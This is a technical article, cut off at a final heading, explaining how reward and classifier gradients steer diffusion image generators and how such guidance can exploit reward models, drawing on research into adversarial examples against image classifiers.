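# Reward model exploitation by gradient guidance, and the precedent of adversarial examples against classifiers

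## How a gradient steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a sample, such as an image, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes how diffusion models and the closely related flow models have become the main way to generate images and video, and how researchers also use them for proteins and molecules. Without guidance, a diffusion model produces samples that resemble its training data.

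Users often want something narrower, such as a picture of a certain class or a picture that people will like. One way to get it is guidance, in which the user takes the gradient of a second network that rates samples and adds it to the diffusion model's own update at each sampling step. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the sample raises the rating fastest. Guidance does not change the diffusion model's weights, so the same model can serve many purposes. Its known weakness is that the rating can rise while the picture gets no better, or gets worse.

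### Noising, denoising and the score

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling data. Take a clean sample x₀, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from about 1 at t = 0 to about 0 at the last step T, so xₜ runs from the clean sample to almost pure noise. This forward process involves no learning. The denoiser is a network trained to predict x₀ from xₜ and t. Many different clean samples could have produced the same xₜ, so the prediction that minimises expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ. This average is called the posterior mean, E[x₀ | xₜ].

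Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly less noisy sample from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a weighted combination of xₜ and the denoiser's estimate of x₀. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this form. The early, noisy steps determine the coarse structure of the picture, while the denoiser's estimate is still a blur of many possible pictures.

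An equivalent description uses the score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), where pₜ is the probability density of samples noised to level t. The score is the direction in which noised samples become more probable fastest. (It has nothing to do with the score that a reward model gives a picture; the shared word is an accident.) Tweedie's formula ties it to the posterior mean:

E[x₀ | xₜ] = ( xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) ) / √ᾱₜ

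For a fixed x₀, the noised sample xₜ has a Gaussian distribution around √ᾱₜ x₀, and the gradient of its log-density is (√ᾱₜ x₀ − xₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ). The score is the average of these gradients over all the clean samples that xₜ might have come from, so the posterior mean replaces x₀, and rearranging gives the formula. A denoiser's estimate of x₀ therefore also gives the score.

### The data manifold

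A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Real pictures lie near a region of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the manifold is flat. Each clean data point is x₀ = Au, where u has d coordinates and the matrix A places them in a space of D dimensions, with d much smaller than D. Clean data then have zero probability of lying outside a d-dimensional subspace.

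Once noise is added, the score exists at every point the sampler might visit. The vector ε has an independent component in each of the D directions, so even a little noise can put xₜ anywhere, and pₜ is therefore positive everywhere.

The flat case also shows how the score keeps samples near the data. An average of points in the subspace lies in the subspace, so the posterior mean has no component outside it. If x⊥ is the component of xₜ outside the subspace, Tweedie's formula gives the score in that direction as −x⊥ / (1 − ᾱₜ). This pulls the sample back towards the data, and the pull is mild at high noise and grows without limit as the noise vanishes. On a curved manifold, an average of points can lie off the manifold, and the blurry early estimates are such averages.

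A network trained only on clean pictures has seen a small part of the space of possible images, and the sampler spends most of its run outside that part. Many image models run the whole process on latents, which are compressed codes that a decoder turns into pixels, but the equations stay the same.

### Rewards and the tilted target

A reward model is a network r(x) that predicts how good a finished sample is. It is usually trained on preference pairs, in which people see two pictures made for the same prompt and pick the better one. Training treats the difference between the two rewards as the log-odds of the choice, so picture a beats picture b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), and adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Only differences in reward are meaningful, and the network gets no information about inputs unlike the pictures that people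 compared. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) lists ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 as the human-preference models that developers routinely use to steer and fine-tune image generators.

Making r as large as possible would be a poor goal, because the input with the highest reward in the whole space need not be a picture. The standard goal is the reward tilt,

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x)),

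where p is the distribution that the diffusion model has learned and λ > 0 sets the strength. Of two equally probable pictures whose rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes e^λ times as probable as the other. An input with p(x) = 0 keeps probability zero whatever its reward. The tilt is also the distribution that maximises expected reward minus 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old; Uehara and colleagues label the two parts "reward" and "naturalness".

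The sampler handles noisy samples, so it needs the score of the tilt after noising. Write q(xₜ | x₀) for the forward process. Bayes' rule gives

q(xₜ | x₀) p(x₀) = pₜ(xₜ) p(x₀ | xₜ).

Multiply both sides by exp(λ r(x₀)) and integrate over x₀. The left side becomes, up to a constant, the density of the noised tilt, and the right side becomes pₜ(xₜ) times a conditional expectation:

p*ₜ(xₜ) ∝ pₜ(xₜ) hₜ(xₜ), with hₜ(xₜ) = E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ]

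Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p*ₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log hₜ(xₜ)

Steering adds one gradient to the model's own score, which is otherwise unchanged. The function hₜ is called the h-function, after Doob's h-transform in probability theory. It is the average of exp(λ r) over the clean samples that xₜ might still turn into.

Classifier guidance, the first method to steer this way, is the special case in which the reward is the log-probability of a class, r(x) = log p(y | x), and λ = 1. The tilt is then p(x) p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | y), the distribution of pictures of class y. Because the added noise does not depend on the label, hₜ(xₜ) is p(y | xₜ), the probability of the class given the noisy sample. In practice, users multiply the gradient by a guidance scale s to strengthen the effect. Setting s = 5 is not quite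 the same as setting λ = 5, because s is applied after averaging over clean samples and λ is applied before.

### Three ways to supply the gradient

The average in hₜ is over every clean sample compatible with xₜ. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real image model, so practical methods use a substitute. The table groups the substitutes by the input given to the network that rates the sample. Here x̂₀(xₜ) is the denoiser's estimate of the posterior mean.

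| Method | Vector added to the score | Input to the rating network | What must be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guidance | λ ∇r(xₜ) | The noisy sample, although the network knows only clean ones | Nothing beyond the reward model |
| Plug-in guidance | Gradient of λ r(x̂₀(xₜ)) with respect to xₜ | An estimate of the clean sample | Nothing beyond the reward model |
| Guidance network | Gradient of the log of a learned hₜ(xₜ) | The noisy sample, with a network trained on noisy ones | A new network that covers all noise levels |

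Naive guidance takes the least compute, with one forward and one backward pass through the reward model per step. Guo and colleagues, who use this name for it, present it as a tempting but faulty choice. One fault, which Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, is that a network trained on clean images gives no meaningful direction when its input is mostly noise. An off-the-shelf network therefore cannot simply replace the classifier in classifier guidance.

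Plug-in guidance steers a diffusion model with an off-the-shelf network. The denoiser predicts a clean image from xₜ, a decoder turns that prediction into pixels if the model works on latents, and the network rates the result. Backpropagation through all these steps gives the gradient of the rating with respect to xₜ. Bansal and colleagues used this method to steer a frozen diffusion model with networks for segmentation, face recognition and object detection, without retraining any of them. The best-known method of this kind is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) writes the DPS gradient as Dₜᵀ ∇r(x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the predicted clean image and the matrix Dₜ contains the derivatives of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. The sampler therefore receives the reward gradient multiplied by Dₜᵀ, and this product may point in a very different direction from the reward gradient itself.

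Plug-in guidance of this kind uses the reward of the average possible image, when it should use the average of the possible images' rewards. The difference between the two is known as the Jensen gap. Suppose that a noisy sample is equally likely to become a face looking left or a face looking right. The posterior mean superimposes the two faces, and the reward of that image can be far from the reward of either face. The gap shrinks as the noise falls and the possibilities narrow to one.

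A more compute-intensive variant draws k complete clean samples that xₜ might become, averages exp(λ r) over them and differentiates the logarithm of the average. Each sample is a plausible picture, but k is usually small because every draw takes computation. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steepest Guidance* that the logarithm of an average over a few draws is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true expectation. Both the reward and the sampling procedure must also be differentiable.

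A guidance network learns the average during training. The developer takes a clean sample, computes its reward, adds noise at a random level, and trains the network to predict either exp(λ r(x₀)) or the plain reward r(x₀) from xₜ. As with the denoiser, minimizing squared error trains the network to predict the target's average given xₜ. With the exponential target, the ideal network is hₜ. Uehara and colleagues describe this version, using training samples from the diffusion model. With the plain reward, the ideal network is the value, E[r(x₀) | xₜ], and λ times its gradient matches the exact term to leading order when λ r varies little. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses the plain reward because it made training more stable, and trains on existing images rather than generated ones.

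A guidance network has to be trained to handle noisy images. Bansal and colleagues cite CLIP, a network that matches images with text, which worked well for guidance only after users retrained it from scratch on noisy images. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* later reduced the training needed by joining the early layers of a frozen diffusion model, which can already process noisy input, to the later layers of a pretrained reward model. Adapting a large version of CLIP this way took about ten hours on a single GPU. The resulting guidance ran 3.7 times as fast as DPS and used half the peak memory, because the gradient no longer has to pass through the full denoiser and the decoder.

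Standard classifier guidance uses a type of guidance network. Ho and Salimans (2022) stress in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the classifier must be trained on noisy data, which generally rules out a ready-made one. Its training loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the ideal classifier also outputs the exact conditional expectation, p(y | xₜ).

Kim's method falls between plug-in guidance and guidance networks. It takes one sampler step from xₜ to a less noisy level s, evaluates a value network there and backpropagates the gradient to xₜ. The method is an ordinary guidance network when s = t, and it is DPS when s = 0 if the value network equals the reward model on clean samples. In Kim's text-to-image tests, two preference rewards were highest when s was 0.6 to 0.8 of t.

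### Steering, fine-tuning and exploitation

Guidance happens at inference time and leaves the diffusion model's weights frozen. Fine-tuning on the reward changes those weights, for example through reinforcement learning or by backpropagating the reward through the sampling steps. Kim notes that a developer must repeat fine-tuning for every new reward, and that it alters the generator for all prompts. The two methods can in theory share a target, because fine-tuning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty also aims at the reward tilt. But guidance applies the gradient to a single sample and can change every coordinate of it, while fine-tuning applies the gradient to weights that all samples share. An exploit that raises the reward of one image may not work when the change must be made through shared weights, so evidence about fine-tuned models applies to guidance only indirectly.

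Selection methods also leave the weights frozen. The simplest, best-of-N, generates N samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. These methods don't use the reward gradient to change samples, so they are a useful comparison for testing whether gradients cause reward model exploitation.

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or over-optimization, is a rise in the reward model's score without a matching rise in the quality that the score was meant to measure. Dandapanthula and Boffi use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for guided samples that gain reward at the expense of fidelity to the learned distribution, and they take the exact tilt as the standard of correctness. If a reward model overrates garish colours in ordinary photographs, the exact tilt will favour garish photographs, which is exploitation in the broad sense even though the sampling is correct by their standard.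 Exploitation can also arise from a gradient that leads off the data manifold, a reward evaluated on inputs unlike the training images, or a poor approximation to ∇ log hₜ.

Ho and Salimans observed early on that classifier-guided sampling can be interpreted as an adversarial attack, in which small changes along a gradient alter a network's output but not the content of the image. The first question here is whether the same mechanism explains the exploitation of learned rewards, and the second is whether a guidance network avoids it. It may, because such a network receives the kind of input it was trained on and its ideal output yields the exact guidance term. However, the sampler uses the network's gradient, not its output, and *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) constructs classifiers whose predictions become almost perfect while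 their gradients stay wrong.

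## Adversarial examples and gradients that point away from the data

Ho and Salimans compared classifier guidance to an adversarial attack. Research on adversarial attacks against classifiers is older than diffusion guidance, and most of it concerns classifiers trained on clean images. In that respect, those classifiers are more like today's reward models than the noise-trained classifiers that Ho and Salimans discussed are.

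### What counts as an adversarial example

A classifier computes one number for each class, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_C(x) into probabilities:

p(y = i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Suppose that it predicts the right class for a picture x. An adversarial example is a changed picture x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, that gets a different prediction. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) states this definition formally. The bound ρ stands in for "no visible difference". Researchers usually measure δ by its Euclidean length (the L2 norm) or by the largest change to any one pixel value (the L∞ norm). A common L∞ bound is 8/255, which is 8 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The content must also stay the same, because if δ turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, the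 new prediction should be different.

Attackers find δ by following a gradient. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step takes the picture outside the permitted region, the attack moves it back inside. It repeats this process tens of times.

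An ordinary error involves no such search. The classifier gets an unaltered picture wrong, and the test error measures how often that happens. Random corruption, such as sensor noise, alters the picture without using the gradient, which makes it far weaker. For a linear output w·x in D dimensions, a step of length ρ along w raises the output by ρ‖w‖, while a random step of the same length typically changes it by only ρ‖w‖/√D. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, √D is about 887. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still misclassify a picture after a tiny change along its gradient.

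Networks also classify some nonsense images with high confidence, even though people cannot recognise them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites the work of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on these images. Neither a nonsense image nor a guided sample, which starts as noise, has an original picture that it must stay close to, so the norm-bounded definition does not literally apply to guidance. The mechanism may still carry over, because in both cases following a gradient changes the network's output without changing the content.

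### On and off the data manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial perturbations move an image off the manifold of images that could really occur. They built a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked classifiers with PGD and then looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about as long as the perturbation, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They got the same result on handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold built from 50 nearest neighbours.

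The letter images have 784 pixels but, for a fixed letter and font, only six degrees of freedom, so even a random direction would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. A right angle is therefore consistent with a gradient that is unrelated to the manifold, and does not show that the gradient has a particular tendency to point away from the data.

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They changed the code from which a generator draws the picture, rather than the pixels, and required that the original class remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. Such examples exist but were much harder to find. The changes were meaningful, such as a bolder stroke or a missing tail on an 8. As the researchers added training data, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate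 of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors. Even so, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) finds that they are powerful too. For a reward model, the counterpart would be a realistic picture with an undeserved rating, and keeping the sampler close to the data would not remove it.

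### Why training leaves the off-manifold gradient free

Consider data with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ = 0 for every example, and a classifier whose learned logit for the positive class is

f(x) = x₁ + 10·x₂.

For an example with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the second weight is (p − y)·x₂, which is always zero because x₂ = 0 in the training data. Gradient descent therefore leaves this weight at its initial value of 10. Evaluating the model on test data cannot reveal the weight's effect, because x₂ = 0 there too.

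The data point (−1, 0) has a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27 for the positive class. A step of 0.2 along x₂ moves the logit to −1 + 10 × 0.2 = +1 and the probability to 0.73. The same change would take a step of 2 along x₁. The gradient is (1, 10), and 99% of its squared length comes from the x₂ component, which points off the data.

The same freedom exists on any manifold. Adding a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold to one of the logits leaves loss and accuracy unchanged for all possible data, but it can give the gradient any value in the directions that leave the manifold. The gradient along the manifold is fixed because the classifier's values there determine it.

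Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more general argument that needs no manifold. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities, loss and accuracy are unchanged at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds one such term to a classifier and radically alters the heatmaps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture the classifier relied on.

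The argument does not apply to classifier guidance, although Kawar and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust guidance. Guidance uses the gradient of log p(y | x), in which g cancels, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that g does not change the gradients of the loss. The argument does not apply to reward models either, because preference training fits the differences between pictures' rewards, and adding a function of the picture to the reward generally changes those differences.

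For gradients of the loss, Srinivas and Fleuret offer a weaker construction, which adds a fast, shallow ripple such as ε sin(m x₁). With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 anywhere but its slope changes by up to 100, so two practically identical classifiers can have very different gradients. A sampler that followed the ripple for any distance would gain at most 0.002 from it, because the ripple stays within 0.001 of zero. Ripples can therefore misdirect single steps but cannot explain a large rise in a score. The slope along x₂ in the linear example can explain one, because it continues for as long as the sampler moves that way.

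Srinivas and Fleuret also measured how loosely accuracy constrains gradients. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An added penalty pushed one network's logit gradients towards the score of the data distribution, and a different penalty pushed another network's gradients away from it. The two networks had similar accuracies, 72.2% and 74.9%. The researchers then started from random inputs, followed each network's logit gradient towards a class, and had an independent classifier label the resulting images. It recognised the intended class in 73% of the images from the first network, 16% of those from the second, and 59% of those from an ordinary network with 78.0% accuracy. None of the images looked realistic.

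What a network could do is one matter, and what ordinary training produces is another. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a result about the latter. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The training data lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. Gradient descent trains the wᵢ, while the output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. Every update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in P, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value.

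Take a point x₀ in P at which k neurons are active. Outside P, the gradient of N is a sum of k of these leftover random vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m, and its squared length is about (k/m)(ℓ/d). The theorem gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16):

‖gradient of N at x₀, outside P‖ ≥ √( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the neurons are active and nine-tenths of the dimensions are unused, the bound is 0.47, regardless of how long training runs or how many examples it uses. A second theorem shows that when the unused dimensions far outnumber the neurons, moving in a single direction outside P can flip the prediction for any data point. The distance needed depends on the point and can be far smaller than the point's length. This direction differs from the gradient at x₀ because it combines the leftover weights of all the neurons, active or not.

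Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, shrinks the leftover weights by a constant factor at every step. Smaller starting weights also help. When Melamed and colleagues tried them on digit images projected onto 32 dimensions, attacks outside the subspace became harder and attacks within it were almost unaffected. Their theorems cover only flat subspaces and networks with one hidden layer, and they leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real photographs vary a little in every direction, so training on them presumably constrains the leftover weights weakly instead of not at all.

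### Adversarial training and gradients that resemble the class

Adversarial training makes the loss depend on what happens near the data. It minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of each training picture:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ; x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss. Each training step first attacks the current batch of pictures, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly.

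In the linear example, the worst δ of length ρ moves the logit towards the wrong class by ρ√(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. With ρ = 0.2 and weights of 1 and 10, the shift is 2.0. With w₂ = 0, it would be 0.2. The second weight now raises the loss on every example without any benefit, so training drives it towards zero. The first weight also adds to the shift, but it separates the classes, so training doesn't reduce it to zero.

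Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 94.1% of clean pictures correctly and 0.7% under an attack of strength 8/255. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.8% and 61.6%.

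Robust classifiers also have gradients that people can interpret. Changing a picture to raise an ordinary classifier's probability for some class tends to add a meaningless, barely visible pattern, whereas doing the same with a robust classifier makes recognisable features of the class appear. Researchers call these gradients perceptually aligned. Kawar and colleagues credit their discovery to Tsipras and others in 2019, and trained a robust classifier for guidance because of them.

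Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect by off-manifold robustness. They measure the average squared change in a classifier's output when a little random noise is added to a picture, then repeat the measurement with only the part of the noise that points off the manifold. The second value divided by the first shows how much of the classifier's sensitivity lies off the manifold. For small noise, the change in output is the gradient times the noise, so this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold (100/101 in the linear example). A classifier that is robust off the manifold therefore has a gradient that lies along the manifold, and the reverse also holds.

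Adversarial training favours the manifold even though it penalises sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju attribute this to the same trade-off as in the linear example. Sensitivity off the manifold can be removed without raising the ordinary part of the loss, whereas removing sensitivity along the manifold raises it, because that sensitivity helps to tell the classes apart.

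They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, estimating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary classifiers were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As robust training grew stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the classifiers' gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a measure of visual similarity. The two were most similar at intermediate robustness, where classifiers were accurate and already insensitive off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect.

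Their comparison used the diffusion score ∇ log p(x | y), but classifier guidance needs ∇ log p(y | x), which is that score minus ∇ log p(x). A gradient can therefore resemble a picture of the class and still be the wrong guidance term.

### Adversarial directions that carry real information

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the troublesome part of the gradient is there because it helps the classifier predict the correct label, not because training failed to remove it, as in the explanation so far. They define a feature as any function of the picture, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, including those that people cannot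 see.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a target class, and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target. They then labelled this adversarial example with the target class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled. When the targets were random, a new network trained only on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, against 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always had the same wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

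Meaningless perturbations could hardly have taught the new network anything about unaltered pictures, because a direction in which real data never vary, like x₂ in the linear example, cannot correlate with any label. So the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

A small change to the linear example shows how this can happen. Let the classes be y = +1 and y = −1, equally common. Let x₁ be y plus Gaussian noise of variance 2, and let x₂ be an independent measurement of the same kind, recorded at one-tenth of the scale. The logit of the optimal classifier is then x₁ + 10·x₂, the same formula as before. A step of 0.2 along x₂ again moves the logit from −1 to +1, but this time the weight of 10 is correct, and the step carries x₂ from the average of one class to the average of the other. Someone who judges changes by their size would still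 see almost no change. The gradient and the step size are the same in both cases, so only the data can distinguish them. Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes in general and trace the vulnerability to this mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distances people use to limit an attack.

This is compatible with the finding that adversarial examples leave the manifold. A picture that combines the visible shape of a dog with the faint patterns of a cat may never occur in nature, which would put it off the manifold, even though the shape and the patterns each occur separately. In the font experiment, Stutz and colleagues measured the distance to transformed copies of the same letter in the same font, so a faint pattern from another letter would have counted as leaving the manifold. People may also partly perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper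 Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the output of these four about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If their output barely changes, Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug, meaning that it depends on a peculiarity of one network's weights.

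The mix of bugs and features depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share that moved the four other networks by less than a tenth of a normal class difference was 64% at strength 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs need the smallest changes, and stronger attacks mostly manipulate features. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers deliberately produced examples that did not transfer to other networks, random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time after the same changes.

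Crawford and colleagues measured transfer between networks, not distance from the manifold. Still, the leftover weights in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues come from the random start, so they differ from one network to the next, and an attack that used them should show up as a bug. On that reading, leftover weights dominate only when the changes to the image are very small. Guidance isn't limited to changes of a few brightness levels, so it can exploit features that many networks share. Crawford and colleagues tested only image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, but if learned rewards behave the same way, a second reward model trained on similar data could give the same undeserved high score. Agreement between the two would then be weak evidence that a picture had improved.

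## What is known about classifier gradients as guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, gave classifier guidance the form that most later work tests. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after adding noise at every level that the sampler passes through. At each step, their sampler moves the mean μ of the Gaussian for the next sample to

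μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | xₜ),

where Σ is the covariance of that Gaussian and s is the guidance scale. To derive the shift, they treat log p(y | x) as a linear function near μ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function gives the same Gaussian with a shifted mean. The approximation holds if the classifier's gradient hardly changes over the distance of one step.

### Higher scores and better pictures

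Dhariwal and Nichol first used a guidance scale of s = 1 with a diffusion model that did not take the class as an input. The classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like that class. When s was raised to 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the content also improved. Pictures generated for the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", for example, looked much more like corgis. If the sampler had mainly been exploiting the classifier, a larger scale should have raised the probability without improving the content. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could increase the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples.

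Their other evidence came from standard metrics. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that generated and real pictures produce in Inception-V3, an image classifier, and lower is better. The Inception Score is high when the classifier assigns each picture confidently to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall in the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall in the region of generated ones. At 256 by 256 pixels, raising s from 1 to 10 cut the FID from 33.0 to 12.0 and raised precision from 0.56 to 0.76, but recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

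A diffusion model that already took the class as an input needed less guidance. Its FID, which measures the match to real pictures (lower is better), was 10.9 without guidance, 4.6 at s = 1 and 9.1 at s = 10. Its Inception Score, which is based on a classifier, kept rising, from 101 to 187 to 284. FID probably got worse between s = 1 and s = 10 because the samples lost variety, since recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 while precision rose slightly.

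Ho and Salimans saw a problem with this evidence. FID and the Inception Score both depend on an image classifier, and the sampler follows the gradient of one. Guidance might therefore improve the metrics by attacking classifiers, without making better pictures. The metrics use a different classifier, Inception-V3, so the attack would have to transfer from one network to the other, which is plausible because adversarial perturbations often transfer.

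They tested the idea by removing the classifier. During training, they hid the class label from the diffusion model some of the time, so that one network learned both the score for a given class and the score for pictures in general. Their sampler, which they called classifier-free guidance, follows

(1 + w) ∇ log pₜ(xₜ | y) − w ∇ log pₜ(xₜ),

where w sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ). With exact scores, the method would therefore match guidance by an ideal classifier at scale w. With learned scores, the difference need not be the gradient of any function at all, which is why Ho and Salimans say that nobody can interpret the method as a gradient attack on a classifier.

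With classifier-free guidance on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the FID fell from 7.27 at guidance strength w = 0 to 2.43 at w = 0.3, then rose to 21.5 at w = 4. The Inception Score rose from 82 to 158 to 421 at the same three settings. Dhariwal and Nichol's best FID at this size, using classifier guidance, was 2.97. Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model twice per step, and with half as many steps its best FID was 3.02, so the two methods performed about the same with similar compute.

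The experiment shows that a sampler can improve FID and the Inception Score without any classifier gradient, so an improvement in these metrics is not in itself a sign of an attack. It does not show how classifier guidance improves them, because two methods can reach the same FID in different ways.

Saturated colours and reduced variety in reward-guided pictures do not by themselves show that an adversarial gradient has exploited the reward model. Strong classifier-free guidance reduces variety too, and Ho and Salimans noticed that it saturates colours, although no adversarial gradient is involved. They also computed the effect of guidance numerically for three Gaussian classes in a plane. As the guidance grew stronger, each class moved away from the others and concentrated in a small region where the classification was confident. Excessive guidance can thus distort samples even when the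 class probabilities are right and the data fill every available dimension.

In *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023) tested for adversarial effects more directly. They ran the generated pictures through a set of off-the-shelf classifiers that were not used for guidance, assuming that a picture can fool one network more easily than many. They adjusted the guidance scales so that the compared methods had nearly the same FID. At an FID of about 3.95, the outside classifiers recognised the requested class in 83.3% of pictures from an improved version of classifier guidance and 87.1% of pictures from classifier-free guidance.

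The guiding classifiers in this comparison were trained on noisy pictures, so noise training does not completely remove the problem. Dinh and colleagues show pictures with odd features that the guiding classifier still rated with high confidence, including a leopard without proper facial features. They tried adding the gradients of related classes in the early steps, such as tiger and panther for a leopard. With standard classifier guidance, this raised recognition by the outside classifiers from 79.7% to 85.0% at the same FID.

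The gap of about four percentage points between classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance is only a rough measure of exploitation. It may understate exploitation, because outside classifiers can respond to the same faint patterns as the guiding classifier. It may also overstate it, because in some failed pictures the diffusion model overrode the guidance and the guiding classifier's confidence stayed low. Dinh and colleagues do not count such pictures as adversarial.

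### Guidance by an adversarially trained classifier

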